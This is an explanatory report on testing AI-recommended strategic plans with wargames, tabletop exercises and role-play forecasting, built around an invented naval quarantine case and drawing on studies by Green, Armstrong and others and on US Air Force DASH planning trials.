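# Testing AI strategic advice with wargames and tabletop exercises

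## What wargames are and why they are used to test AI advice

In a wargame, people or programs make decisions for opposing sides and deal with the consequences over several turns. Armed forces have used wargames for two centuries to train officers and try out plans. Civilians play them too. *Shall We Play a Game?* (2023), a short guide from Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists natural disasters and economic cooperation among their subjects. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, often with no active opponent and few or no rules. Some evaluators now use both to test plans that AI systems recommend.

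### The missing counterfactual

Strategic advice can't be checked against a known correct answer. If an AI system writes a program, someone can run it, and if it reads a scan, a biopsy can show whether it was right. But a leader who follows strategic advice sees only the result of that choice, not what would have happened under the alternative.

In one invented case, a hostile state is importing weapons by sea, and a government wants to stop the shipments without starting a war. Its staff have prepared a blockade, which would close the ports to all traffic and which international law treats as an act of war. An AI system recommends a quarantine instead, in which the navy stops and searches ships, turns back those that carry weapons and lets food and fuel through. The leader orders the quarantine, and four months later the shipments have dwindled and nobody has fired a shot. John F. Kennedy's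 government also chose the word "quarantine" for its ring of warships around Cuba in 1962.

The outcome of the quarantine doesn't show whether the advice was good, because no one knows what a blockade would have done. It might have led to a sea battle, or it might have ended the shipments in three weeks because the other side was bluffing. If the quarantine had gone wrong on the tenth day, we still couldn't tell whether the advice was bad, since a blockade might have gone worse.

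*Y(q)* is the outcome under the quarantine and *Y(b)* is the outcome under the blockade. The value of the advice is *Y(q)* − *Y(b)*, but the leader only ever observes one of the two outcomes, and statisticians call the other the counterfactual. Medical researchers work around this problem by treating one large group of patients, leaving a similar group untreated and comparing the average outcomes, but nobody has a large group of similar crises to divide in two.

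Studying past crises is of limited help. Murphy (2017), who wrote *Wargames & the Scientific Method* as a US Air Force officer at the Air War College, points out that history offers one fixed outcome, which people who study it may come to see as inevitable. A game lets them replay the event and explore other possible outcomes. An evaluator can therefore play the crisis once with the quarantine and once with the blockade, and compare the game results *G(q)* and *G(b)*.

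That comparison can stand in for the real one only if the game resembles the world in the respects that determine which plan is better. An error in the game biases the comparison only if it hurts one plan more than the other. For instance, players know that nobody will drown, so they may send a freighter through a naval cordon more readily than a real government would. That makes both plans look worse than they are, but it probably affects the quarantine more, because a quarantine depends on ships agreeing to stop.

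### One turn of a game

Throughout this report, Blue is the side whose plan the game tests, Red is its opponent, and control is the team that runs the game. The sponsor is the organisation that pays for the game and wants an answer from it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) uses blue simply for friendly forces, with further colours for local security forces, neutral civilians and others. It distinguishes Red from a "red team", which is a group that challenges an organisation's assumptions, with or without a game.

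In the quarantine case, one turn might go like this.

1. Control describes the situation to each side separately. Blue learns that a freighter left a foreign port two days ago. Only Red knows that there are soldiers aboard.
2. The two sides, in different rooms, decide what to do and write their orders on a turn sheet. Blue sends two frigates to stop and search the freighter. Red tells its captain to keep going and sends a submarine to follow the frigates.
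3. The sheets go to the adjudicator, the person, panel or program that decides what each move achieves, whether by dice and tables or by plain judgement. The ruling: the frigates stop the ship, a sailor dies in a scuffle on deck, and the submarine stays hidden.
4. Control updates the map and tells each side what it would know in reality. Blue hears about the dead sailor and nothing about the submarine.
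5. The clock moves forward three days, and the next turn begins from there. Blue cannot take back the boarding.

Any planning staff can do the first two steps, but the fifth makes this a game. The *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, from NATO's Allied Command Transformation, allows turns to last anywhere from a few minutes to several days. There must be enough turns for players to face the consequences of their earlier choices, but few enough to leave time to think. A run is one complete play of the game. To test the AI's advice, control would start some runs with Blue carrying out the recommended quarantine and others with Blue carrying out the blockade. The blockade is the comparator, the alternative plan against which the recommendation is judged.

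The opposing side, Red, matters as much as the clock, because a written plan is tested only against the objections its author has thought of. William McCarty Little, who established wargaming at the US Naval War College, wrote in 1912 that a wargame's power lay in "a live, vigorous enemy in the next room".

*Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming* (Caffrey, 2000) traces the cycle of orders, ruling and partial report to Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian war counsellor at Breslau, who in 1811 built a model of real terrain and used blocks to represent military units. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who worked out casualties from tables and a roll of dice and told each player only what a commander would have known. In 1824 his son, a lieutenant, moved the game onto ordinary topographical maps, which made it cheap and portable. General von Müffling, the Prussian chief of staff, was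 bored at the start of a demonstration but won over by the end, and he soon ordered every garrison to play. The younger Reisswitz's fellow officers resented the time it took, and he killed himself in 1827. The game's German name, *Kriegsspiel*, literally means "wargame".

### Five formats

People use the word "wargame" for events that have little in common, so an event's name is less useful than knowing who opposes the plan, who decides what happens, and what the sponsor gets at the end.

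| Format | Who opposes | Who decides results | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar wargame | Experts speaking for the other actors | A facilitator or umpire, mostly by judgement | Expert opinions and the reasons for them |
| Matrix game | Any player who argues against an action | An umpire or the whole group, after hearing the arguments | A chain of events, with the case for and against each |
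| Course-of-action (COA) wargaming | Usually members of the same staff, playing the enemy | The staff, by judgement or with tables | A comparison of plans and their weak points |
| Crisis simulation | Teams playing rival governments | Control | A record of what leaders chose, and how close they came to war |
| Tabletop exercise | Often nobody | Often nobody; a facilitator moves the talk along | Gaps in plans and procedures |

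The *tabletop exercise* is the easiest to misuse. The US Naval Postgraduate School classes it as a discussion-based exercise. A tabletop exercise on the quarantine would bring admirals and lawyers together and ask them what they would do if a freighter refused to stop. They might discover that nobody in the room has the authority to order warning shots, which would be useful to know. But the exercise would not show whether the quarantine beats the blockade, because no participant is trying to defeat either.

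A *seminar wargame* can look much like an ordinary discussion. In the lecture *What Strategic Wargaming Can Teach Us*, Sabin (2021), a retired King's College London professor who designed wargames for his students, complains that many so-called wargames are large unstructured discussions. He looks for players who represent groups with conflicting aims, and for rulings that carry the game through unscripted rounds, so that players must deal with the results of their earlier decisions. The UK Ministry of Defence holds seminar games to a similar standard, with decisions and consequences, but NATO Allied Command Transformation describes the seminar game as a structured discussion with no formal adjudication. A sponsor who buys "a seminar wargame" could therefore get either kind, and only the British kind would test a plan by making players face its consequences.

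In a *matrix game*, a player states an action and argues why it would succeed. Red's player might announce that the freighter sails on, arguing that the captain's family is at home within the regime's reach and that Blue has never fired on a merchant ship. Other players reply briefly, and a ruling follows. The format can handle almost any move a player can describe, including ones the designers never imagined, but it also gives persuasive speakers an advantage.

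In theory, *COA wargaming* comes closest to the problem of the two plans. A course of action (COA) is one complete plan among several that a commander could choose, and the staff step each one through action, reaction and counteraction to compare them. The UK Ministry of Defence thinks COA wargaming is probably the most common form of wargaming in defence, but warns against treating the two as synonyms. Its weakness as a test is that the officers playing the enemy often helped to write the plans and have to work with the other authors afterwards.

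A *crisis simulation* deals with political and military decisions short of war or at its start, such as the quarantine. Sabin observes that most strategic games can field player teams for only the few most prominent states, so the control team has to act for everybody else, sometimes including the local states whose reactions the crisis depends on. The quarantine works only if shipping companies, and the countries whose flags their ships fly, tolerate the searches. If one member of the control team decides that they do, that person has done much to decide the outcome of the test.

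### Three purposes, one of which is a test

Wargames are used for training, exploration and analysis. The two military handbooks divide them more simply, into games that teach the players and games that inform someone else. Murphy divides them more finely and draws the distinction that matters for AI advice, between games that suggest a hypothesis and games that test one.

Training games are meant to teach the players. Murphy describes a class at the Marine Corps War College that played a commercial game of the Peloponnesian War, in which both sides quickly found that they did not have the resources to do everything they wanted. The game taught a good lesson in strategy but produced no new knowledge about Sparta. Murphy notes that when a game drills a specific skill, its designers must already know the right response. Because the game is built around that response, it cannot show that the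 response is wrong.

Exploration means looking for possibilities nobody had thought of. In one run of the quarantine, Red might hide missile parts in grain shipments, which the quarantine allows through. That could be reason enough to reject the recommendation. But one run cannot show how likely Red would be to try this, or whether the blockade has an equally serious flaw that did not come up. In the UK Ministry of Defence's terms, a wargame can show that an outcome is plausible but not that it is probable.

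Analysis makes the stronger claim, so it requires more of the evaluator, who has to say beforehand which result would count against the advice, then play the recommendation and the comparator from the same starting position more than once. The staff ride run by Helmuth von Moltke, the Prussian chief of staff, was an early relative of this method. According to Caffrey, Moltke took his war college students to a likely invasion route and asked each for a battle plan, starting with the most junior so that nobody would defer to a superior. Once they had agreed on a plan, he divided them into two equal sides to play it out on a map. He reasoned that a plan that could beat some of the cleverest officers in Prussia could probably beat any enemy. The next day a few hundred soldiers marched part of the route to check the timings. The procedure had no comparator because the students played only the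 agreed plan. Moltke could learn whether it survived a good opponent, but not whether one of the rejected plans would have done better.

A single game can do some of each, but the UK Ministry of Defence repeats the advice of Francis McHugh, who wrote the US Naval War College's manual in 1966, to choose one main purpose. This matters because a trainer may rightly steer events so that players meet the problem they came to learn about, but doing the same in a test would spoil it.

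### Where the AI sits

An AI system can occupy three seats in such a game, and discussions of "AI wargaming" often run them together.

The AI can be the *author of the advice*. It recommends the quarantine, and people play out the consequences. This is the role being tested, and the evaluator hopes to find the AI's mistakes.

A language model can be a *simulated player*, making a side's decisions in place of people. Its mistakes can be hard to notice. If the model playing Red gives in too easily, the quarantine will look more effective than it is. Whether a game without human players counts as a wargame is disputed. NATO Allied Command Transformation requires human players and classes a contest between automated sides as simulation-assisted analysis, however many times it runs. The broader definition at the start of this section allows programs to play, but the NATO objection matters because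 a wargame traditionally gives its sponsor a record of how people decide.

Finally, the AI can be the adjudicator. Neither handbook advises against using a machine in this role, and computer simulations have long decided the results of some games. But an adjudicator's errors directly affect the score.

A wargame is a less reliable test when one AI system fills more than one role. Suppose the model that recommended the quarantine also plays Red and rules on the moves. If it wrongly predicts that merchant captains always stop when a warship signals, it will recommend searches, play captains who stop, and rule that stopping was realistic. The quarantine will succeed in every run, but the evaluator will have measured only how far the model's advice, moves and rulings agree with one another.

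Experts disagree about what a wargame can show, and three views recur. According to Sabin and both military handbooks, games generate insights and questions, but other methods have to supply the answers. Murphy argues that carefully designed games provide evidence for or against a hypothesis, much as case studies and behavioural experiments do, and he calls the refusal to count them "hopelessly naïve". The third view relies on AI players, which could replay a crisis far more often than any group of officials has time to. Air Marshal Stringer raised this prospect in a 2019 lecture at King's College London. Sabin, who reports it, doubts that any set of rules could capture enough of a modern crisis to make the repetitions worthwhile.

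## What game results have predicted about real conflicts

If the quarantine beats the blockade in a game, the weight a sponsor should give that result depends partly on how well past games have predicted real conflicts. Those games might have predicted three different things.

A game can be used to predict three things about a real conflict. The first is what the parties will decide, for instance that the other government will tell its freighters to turn back. The second is how events will turn out, such as how many ships get through, whether there is a sea battle, and how long the crisis lasts. The third is which plan is better. Anyone testing an AI system's advice needs to know which plan is better, but the experiments test predictions of decisions. The evidence about events consists mostly of famous historical cases. There is hardly any evidence about which plan is better, because only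 one plan is carried out and no one can see how the others would have gone.

### Green's experiments

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, asked people who didn't know the results of real past conflicts what the parties had decided. He began with six conflicts in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002) and added three in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005). He changed the names in most of the conflicts and discarded the answers of anyone who identified the real case.

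One of the conflicts was a 1975 dispute over water. Syria had dammed the Euphrates and begun to fill the reservoir, which cut the flow to Iraq. Both countries massed troops on their border, and Saudi Arabia called them together. Participants had to choose among three outcomes: Iraq declares war, Iraq bombs the dam, or Syria releases more water. In the real dispute, Syria released more water.

Green compared three ways of forecasting. Some students read a description of the conflict and picked an option. Game theorists did the same by email, knowing that Green would publish their names. Other students acted the conflict out, which Green calls simulated interaction. Each student read one role and then the description before meeting the people playing the other roles. In a pay dispute at a hospital, two students played managers, two played the nurses' union and one played a mediator, whom the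 others had to accept if they had not settled within 30 minutes. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If time ran out, the players wrote down what they thought the group would have decided.

The table gives the share of correct forecasts for the eight conflicts in which the parties dealt with each other directly. "Chance" is the share expected from picking options at random.

| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Role-players |
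|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists' protest over state support | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| American football pay dispute | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker's plan to sell through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Steel company's investment decision | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance over pay | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
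| Iraq and Syria's water dispute | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| **Average of the eight** | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |
| **Number of forecasts** | | 354 | 101 | 105 |

(The working paper, Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, has 32% of 357 forecasts for the students, a figure that still circulates.)

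The result differed from what people expected. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students, managers and mediators how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 30% for unaided novices, 40% for role-players and 50% for game theorists. Game theorists with less than five years in the field were right slightly more often than those with more experience.

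Forecasters who used structured analogies, listing similar past conflicts and using their outcomes to predict the new one, had intermediate accuracy. Experts on conflict working alone made 60 forecasts this way and got 45% right, while experts using unaided judgement did about as well as chance.

The role-players' record improved further when only their most common answer was counted. That answer was right in seven of eight conflicts, compared with three of eight for the game theorists. This is the most encouraging published result for anyone who wants to run a game several times.

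### How solid is the 62%?

The 105 simulated-interaction forecasts covered only eight conflicts. The ten groups that played the water dispute all read the same description and had the same real outcome to match. If the wording of that description happened to favour a peaceful settlement, all ten groups had the same advantage. Having more groups play the dispute would show more about how people respond to that description, but not how well the method predicts other conflicts.

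Eight conflicts are enough to show that role-players beat game theorists on this set, but too few to estimate how often role-playing would be right elsewhere. If the two methods were equally good, the role-players would come out ahead in all eight about once in 256 tries, which is the *P* = 0.004 that Green reports. The usual 95% interval for seven successes out of eight runs from 47% to nearly 100%, and that assumes a random sample of conflicts. Green acknowledges that his sample is small, and it wasn't random either, because he needed cases with good published accounts or with participants who would talk to him.

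The lists of options also made the task easier than real forecasting. For six of the eight conflicts, somebody drew up the list after the conflict had ended, so the real outcome was certain to be on it. Green showed the role-players the list before they started and told them they would have to match their decision to one of the options, whereas a government in a crisis has no such list. Five people later compared the options with what had really happened, and for three of the conflicts most of them thought no option matched completely. Green then had them rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. The role-players' forecasts averaged 6.6. The game theorists' averaged 4.3, barely better than the 4.1 for a random choice.

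Most of the published objections were about whether Green had been fair to game theory. Ido Erev and colleagues, and separately Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict. Green responded by adding the three new conflicts, which were of types that game theorists had written forecasts about. The theorists' score rose from 26% to 39%, and the role-players got 63%. Green concedes another objection, that there's no sign the theorists built formal models. They spent about 40 minutes on each case, so he may have tested their hunches. Gary Bolton objected that designing a role-play already takes some knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog summary of the debate. In his reply, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), Green maintained that none of this threatened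 his conclusion. The dispute matters less for wargames, because the role-players' lead over chance doesn't depend on how well anybody used game theory.

Leaving out one case made game theorists look worse in the comparison. The first study included a conflict between a drug company's board and the consumers of one of its drugs, though nobody played the consumers. Game theorists got that case right 84% of the time and role-players 76%. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School, argued in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002) that the case didn't belong because role-playing is meant for conflicts in which the parties interact, and Green dropped it. Adding it to the eight later conflicts would give averages of 63% for role-players and 37% for game theorists. Role-players would still lead, but game theorists would no longer look as inaccurate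 as untrained students.

Armstrong was hardly a neutral judge, since he had supplied the role-play results for four of the first six conflicts and had promised Green that the journal would accept the paper if Green gave reasonable answers to the reviewers. He disclosed the promise in his comment. He thought the design favoured game theory, because the theorists were volunteers with a reputation to protect and many of the students were a captive audience in class. He also asked for someone who believed in game theory to repeat the work.

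Armstrong and Green also ran the follow-up studies. Armstrong's 2001 chapter on role playing reports that 56% of 143 role-play predictions were correct, against 16% of 172 expert opinions, but Green reused much of that data. In 2005 Green could find no comparison of this kind except his own and Armstrong's. *Role Thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested the common advice to put yourself in the other side's shoes. The study used 101 forecasts from 27 naval postgraduate students and 107 from undergraduates, all of whom thought through the other parties' roles without playing them. Doing this didn't make their forecasts more accurate. Groups of novices who played the same nine conflicts got 60% right. These results give some support for using a live opponent, but they aren't an independent replication.

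### From decisions to plans

Suppose the 62% is correct. It still doesn't tell us how often a game will pick the better plan.

To compare the quarantine with the blockade, the players must get Red's response to each one right. If each forecast is right 62% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right 38% of the time. If each plan involves three decisions by Red, all six are right about 6% of the time. Using the majority forecast of ten or so groups, which was right in seven conflicts out of eight, raises that to about 45%, though a rate estimated from eight cases may be unreliable. These figures are too pessimistic because a game can rank two plans correctly even if some of its decisions are wrong, but Green's data can't show how often that happens.

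Predicting a choice is also different from judging whether it is a good one. Most of the groups who played the football dispute predicted that the players would strike for most of the season, but Green did not need to ask whether the strike was good for the players. He expects better forecasts to lead to better decisions, and a union does have an advantage if it knows which offer the other side will accept. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* makes the same claim for foreign policy and recommends that leaders use simulated interaction to reduce bad outcomes. The claim is plausible, but nobody in this line of research measured it. Armstrong listed the effect on decisions as a topic for future studies, and the 2002 paper explicitly leaves out the value of role-playing for generating strategic ideas.

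### Three historical cases

**The Naval War College.** Between the world wars, American naval officers repeatedly played wargames against Japan at the Naval War College in Newport. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, later told the college that so many people had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the war was a surprise", apart from the kamikaze attacks. The UK Ministry of Defence quotes him in its wargaming handbook.

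John Curry, who has republished and replayed many old military games, checked this against the college's 1936 rules and scenarios, and lists what the games got wrong in *Professional Wargaming* (2020). The games centred on one decisive daytime gun battle between big ships, with a single commander controlling the fleet. Aircraft played a minor role, and there were no convoys. In the real war, air power dominated, there were many smaller actions, and most gun battles took place at night, when the Japanese were particularly good. The Japanese also had a torpedo with a range of 20,000 metres. Until 1943 the Americans didn't understand this and blamed its hits on submarines.

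Curry doesn't blame the designers for a weapon that naval intelligence had missed, and he warns against judging the games by their rules alone, since some scenarios were deliberately unlikely. He still thinks the games were very useful. Nimitz may well have been right that the officers were prepared. But if people play a war in enough different ways, almost anything that happens will resemble one of the games, and forecasting the war would have meant picking out that game in advance.

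**The SIGMA games.** In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran a series of games, called SIGMA, on the war in Southeast Asia. According to Mason, in *Prediction and Validation in Wargaming*, the early games predicted a long war with heavy casualties, ending in stalemate, and the department then had the game redesigned, which gave results better for the United States. The early games were mostly right. The war was long and bloody, and American troops left in 1973 without winning, but it did not end in stalemate, because North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975. Mason, a consultant, gives no source for the redesign, the claim that would most damage the sponsor.

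Another game from the Vietnam War comes closer to a test of plans. Knowledge at Wharton's *Role Playing as a Forecasting Tool* describes a role-play by senior American officers in which not bombing North Vietnam worked better than either limited or full-scale bombing. The game may have been one of the SIGMA games, but the article doesn't name it. The officers had ranked three plans, as the evaluator in the quarantine case wants to do. The administration ignored the ranking and bombed. Nobody knows how the war would have gone without the bombing, though people now cite the game as a success.

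**Ukraine.** Curry also compares two published board games with the fighting that began in 2014. Joseph Miranda's *Millennium Wars: Ukraine* (2003) assumed that Russia would send perhaps 150,000 troops and that NATO would immediately send as many. The 2014 war in the Donbas involved mostly small units, drones and a contest for international opinion on social media, and Curry calls Miranda's assumptions about scale completely wrong.

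He wrote that in 2020. Two years later Russia invaded with a force roughly the size Miranda had assumed, but NATO sent no troops. The game had never specified when the war would happen, so it was a clear miss in 2020 and half right in 2022.

The other game, by Brian Train, appeared on 16 March 2014, when Russian soldiers were already in Crimea. Train later added airfields at Kyiv and Odesa, a separate enclave for Sevastopol and more actions short of combat, and he described his original game as "half right and half wrong". These are hobby games, so they may be worse than the classified ones, but anyone can look up what they contained before the event.

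### Remembered successes don't make a hit rate

A hit rate is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions. The historical literature contains many correct predictions. Mason reports that in 1940 German officers played out the supply of an invasion of Russia and found that it would gradually break down as the army advanced. Hitler ignored them. In 1999 the managers of Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, role-played their competitors in a newly split market. They also ignored the result because it was so far from what they believed. A manager later told Green that the role-play had been right and that the mistake had cost them.

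People rarely write up a game whose prediction was wrong and which the leader rightly ignored. If a hundred staffs had each played a coming war, and forty had been right by luck or skill, we might hear about five of those forty and not know how many had played. Curry found that most of the Cold War's larger land games remain classified or unavailable, or that nobody can find their records. The errors he found don't give a rate, because he was looking for errors. He would like to see studies of large samples of old games, and until someone does one, the share of games that were right is unknown.

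Even with the full list, somebody would have to decide what counts as a correct prediction. Armstrong studied a royalty negotiation between a forecasting institute and the publisher of its journal, in which the real parties broke off the contract. Role-players broke it off in 42% of the plays, while people using unaided judgement put the chance at 12%. If the majority outcome counts as the prediction, role-playing was wrong, yet it would have been the better warning. Green could compare his results with chance because he had fixed the options, but nobody can say how often a random guess would have matched a prediction like "a long war with heavy casualties".

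### Can a game validate a plan?

Many professional wargame designers would regard the search for a hit rate as a mistake. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Elizabeth Bartels, then a doctoral candidate at the RAND Corporation's graduate school, argues that games cannot validate anything without other kinds of analysis. Engineers can check a model of how fast a tank crosses rough ground by driving a tank, but human decisions depend on context, personality and experience in ways that no game fully reproduces. For future wars, there are also no data on the weapons or the opponents. She advises people to learn from games rather than try to prove things with them. She allows that playing out an idea against competition can show whether it is feasible and expose weaknesses that could make it fail.

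Mason makes a similar argument but goes further, concluding that games cannot predict real outcomes because the model is never perfect, the real environment changes in unexpected ways, and people bring their own biases and skills. I think this conclusion is too strong, because all three points also apply to Green's role-plays. His students knew little about hospital management and had at most an hour in a lecture theatre, yet they did twice as well as chance. An imperfect model can still be informative, and we can measure how informative it is, at least for decisions.

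There is also a reply that doesn't need games to be good at forecasting at all. Jim Rohrer, writing about classroom battles in *Validating the Microcosm in Experimental Wargaming*, proposes playing two battle plans repeatedly under the same rules and comparing how often each one wins. Since errors that hurt both plans equally cancel out, such a comparison can be right even when both forecasts are wrong. If *e(q)* is the game's error for the quarantine, *G(q)* − *Y(q)*, and *e(b)* its error for the blockade, then

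*G(q)* − *G(b)* = [*Y(q)* − *Y(b)*] + [*e(q)* − *e(b)*]

The game ranks the plans correctly unless the difference between the two errors is big enough to reverse the real difference. Suppose the quarantine would really score 70 out of 100 and the blockade 50. If they score 40 and 30 in the game, both forecasts are bad but the ranking is still right. If they score 40 and 45, the blockade ranks first, even though its forecast is now much closer to the truth.

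So comparison does need less than prediction, but what it needs is hard to check. Playing more runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't change *e(q)* − *e(b)*. Rohrer suggests two ways to deal with the errors themselves, one of which is to repeat the comparison under different versions of the rules. Curry's research shows how much the choice of rules could matter. In four sets of rules from the Cold War, the chance that a Soviet T-62 tank would hit and destroy a stationary British Chieftain at 750 metres ranged from 6% to 96%. The rules define a turn differently, but that can't explain a gap of this size. A plan that relies on holding ground with tanks could win under one set and lose under another, and an evaluator who used only one set wouldn't find out.

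His other suggestion is to play historical battles and see whether the results match. The British navy did something like this continuously during the Second World War. At the Western Approaches Tactical Unit, Captain Gilbert Roberts and his staff replayed recent U-boat attacks on the floor, worked out better tactics for the escorts, taught them to ship captains and used the captains' reports to correct the game. Because new convoy battles kept happening, an error in the game had a good chance of showing up at sea. The unit also used a map game to test whether groups of warships could rush to help convoys under attack, and the plan worked in practice.

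A government in the quarantine case doesn't have a series of new crises to test the game on. Its evaluators could run the Cuban crisis of 1962 through the game, disguised as Green disguised his conflicts, and see whether the quarantine ends as Kennedy's did. If it did, they would have a reason to trust how the game treats quarantines. The test wouldn't show whether the game treats blockades accurately, because Kennedy didn't order one, and an error there could reverse the ranking of the two just as easily.

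## Stating the advice as a claim a game can test

Before anyone plays the quarantine against the blockade, the evaluator has to turn the AI's recommendation into a claim that a game could contradict. "Impose a quarantine" is an instruction, and no result contradicts an instruction. "Consider a quarantine while keeping other options open" is worse, because it fits whatever happens. A testable version has blanks to fill in:

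> If Blue does *[plan]* rather than *[comparator]*, starting from *[conditions]*, then by *[date]* *[result]* will be better. *[Finding]* would count against this.

For the quarantine, it might read:

> The game starts with Red's forces at normal readiness and one freighter already at sea. If the navy stops and searches ships instead of closing the ports, then after 60 days no more weapons will have landed than if it had closed them, and fewer people will have died. The claim fails if, compared with closing the ports and averaged over the runs, searching ships lets more weapons land or leads to at least as many deaths.

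The comparator should be the plan the government would otherwise carry out, since almost anything looks good next to a feeble alternative. The conditions mark where the advice applies: if Red's fleet has already put to sea, a defeat for the quarantine isn't a defeat for this claim. The date can decide the winner. A blockade that stops the weapons in three weeks beats a quarantine that takes four months if the game ends on day 30, but by day 120 it may have caused a famine. Unless the damaging finding is in writing before the first run, the losing plan's supporters can always blame the players. (If one plan lands fewer weapons and the other costs fewer lives, the verdict depends on how the sponsor weights the two.)

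In War on the Rocks, Bartels gives sponsors a rule of thumb that if the answer they want is a number, a wargame isn't the best way to get it. The claim above fits that rule only because it uses its counts of weapons and deaths to rank the plans. Bartels also thinks games help most before the people in charge have settled on an approach, so an evaluator should ask the sponsor which result would change the decision, and not run the game if none would.

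### Taking the recommendation apart

The quarantine can fail because Red behaves unexpectedly, the ships and sensors can't do the job, or Blue carries out the plan badly. A game can test for only some of these problems.

| The advice assumes that... | It is about | What a game can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Red's captains stop when a warship orders them to | The opponent | Whether people in Red's position, with reasons to resist, choose to stop |
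| Red won't retaliate somewhere else | The opponent | Whether Red's players look for another way to hurt Blue, and what they find |
| Two frigates can find and board every suspect ship | Capabilities | Nothing directly, because the designers supply the figure; replaying with a lower one shows whether the ranking depends on it |
| Ministers authorise warning shots within hours | Blue's execution | How long the decision takes, if the players are people who would really make it |
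| Boarding parties search ships without killing anyone | Blue's execution | Nothing; at best the rules contain a dice roll for it |

The AI may not have written these assumptions down. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave language models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve staff documents, and asked for the analysis that a military staff writes before it proposes any plan. Planning experts listed 1,257 things the analyses should contain or avoid, and another model checked the analyses against the list. The best of twenty models got 62% of the items right. Across the models, the analyses included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright but only 33% of the judgments that the writer had to infer. About six in ten of the missed points were left out entirely. The models were particularly weak at anticipating the decisions that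 the situation would later force on the commander. A plan needs to anticipate such decisions, for example what to do when the first freighter refuses to stop. The study had no human analyses for comparison, so a human staff might have left out just as much.

The evaluator should therefore question the AI about its assumptions before the game and record the answers. If the evaluator fills the gaps instead, the game tests the evaluator's ideas as well as the AI's.

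### How a staff wargames its plans

In American joint doctrine, the staff wargames courses of action (COAs) after it has analysed the mission and drafted several plans, and before it compares them. An article on CIMSEC, the website of the Center for International Maritime Security, classes COA wargaming as an analytic game rather than a training one.

The Marine Corps Association's *Marine Corps Planning Web* lists the steps. The staff start with the commander's guidance, the criteria by which the commander will judge the plans, and intelligence studies of the ground and the enemy. They decide how much of the plan to play. They can follow a sequence of key events, one route from start to finish (the "avenue in depth"), a strip across the whole area (the "belt") or a single critical place (the "box"). A Red cell plays the enemy and a Green cell plays civilians and other outsiders, and both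 present their own plans before the first turn. Each turn then has four steps, shown here for the quarantine:

1. *Action.* Blue's officers say which frigates will stop the freighter, where, and what they expect to achieve.
2. *Reaction.* The Red cell sends a submarine to follow the frigates, and the staff estimate the probable outcome of the encounter.
3. *Civilian reaction.* The Green cell announces that insurers have doubled their rates and that two grain ships have turned back.
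4. *Counteraction.* Blue works out what else it needs, perhaps aircraft that can hunt submarines, and changes the plan.

A recorder enters each turn on a worksheet. The staff also fill in a synchronization matrix, a grid of what every unit does at each stage, which shows when two tasks need the same frigate on the same day. After playing all the plans, the staff compare them against the commander's criteria.

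The fourth step helps improve plans but makes the procedure awkward to use as a test. Each time Red finds a weakness, Blue fixes it, so by the tenth turn the plan may have little to do with what the AI recommended. An evaluator can still use COA wargaming first, giving both plans the same number of cycles and recording the changes, and then play the revised plans against a new Red team that hasn't seen them.

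Staffs misuse the procedure when the planners also play the enemy, because they tend to think of reactions their plan already answers. They also estimate the outcome of each encounter, so an optimistic belief about submarines enters the game twice. *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, an essay on the same site, describes what a separate Red can do. Blue had assembled the largest amphibious assault force since Okinawa in 1945, and its plan seemed on track until Red acted, using an approach to war designed with Blue in mind. Lack of time also causes problems, since units in a hurry often omit steps of the planning process, according to the US Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process*.

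### Trials of AI-written plans

The best-known trials are the US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software companies build planning tools for military crews. In the second, in July 2025, the tools matched aircraft and weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude as saying that AI tools produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the AI's plans had subtle errors and wouldn't have worked. Claude's example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that picked an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. He blamed the errors on the developers having had two weeks.

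The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". That doesn't contradict Claude, because the human plans may also have been flawed. The account also reports that one tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and that a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90%. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem, more than any staff could check.

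In the third experiment, in September 2025, crews from the United States, Canada and Britain planned airstrikes, moved aircraft away from damaged bases and protected a drifting ship. According to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, an article from the US military's media service, the AI tools took less than a minute, while the humans took about 19 minutes. The article also reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the humans' plans.

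The Air Force judged the plans itself, and its account gives neither the number of plans nor the standard they had to meet. The account compares the best of several tools with the typical human result. The organisers simulated weather only by having people announce closures and delays, so the experiment did little to test for the kind of error Claude had described. Most importantly, "viable" means that a plan could be carried out. No opponent tried to defeat these plans, so a viable quarantine plan could still lose to an opponent's workable blockade plan.

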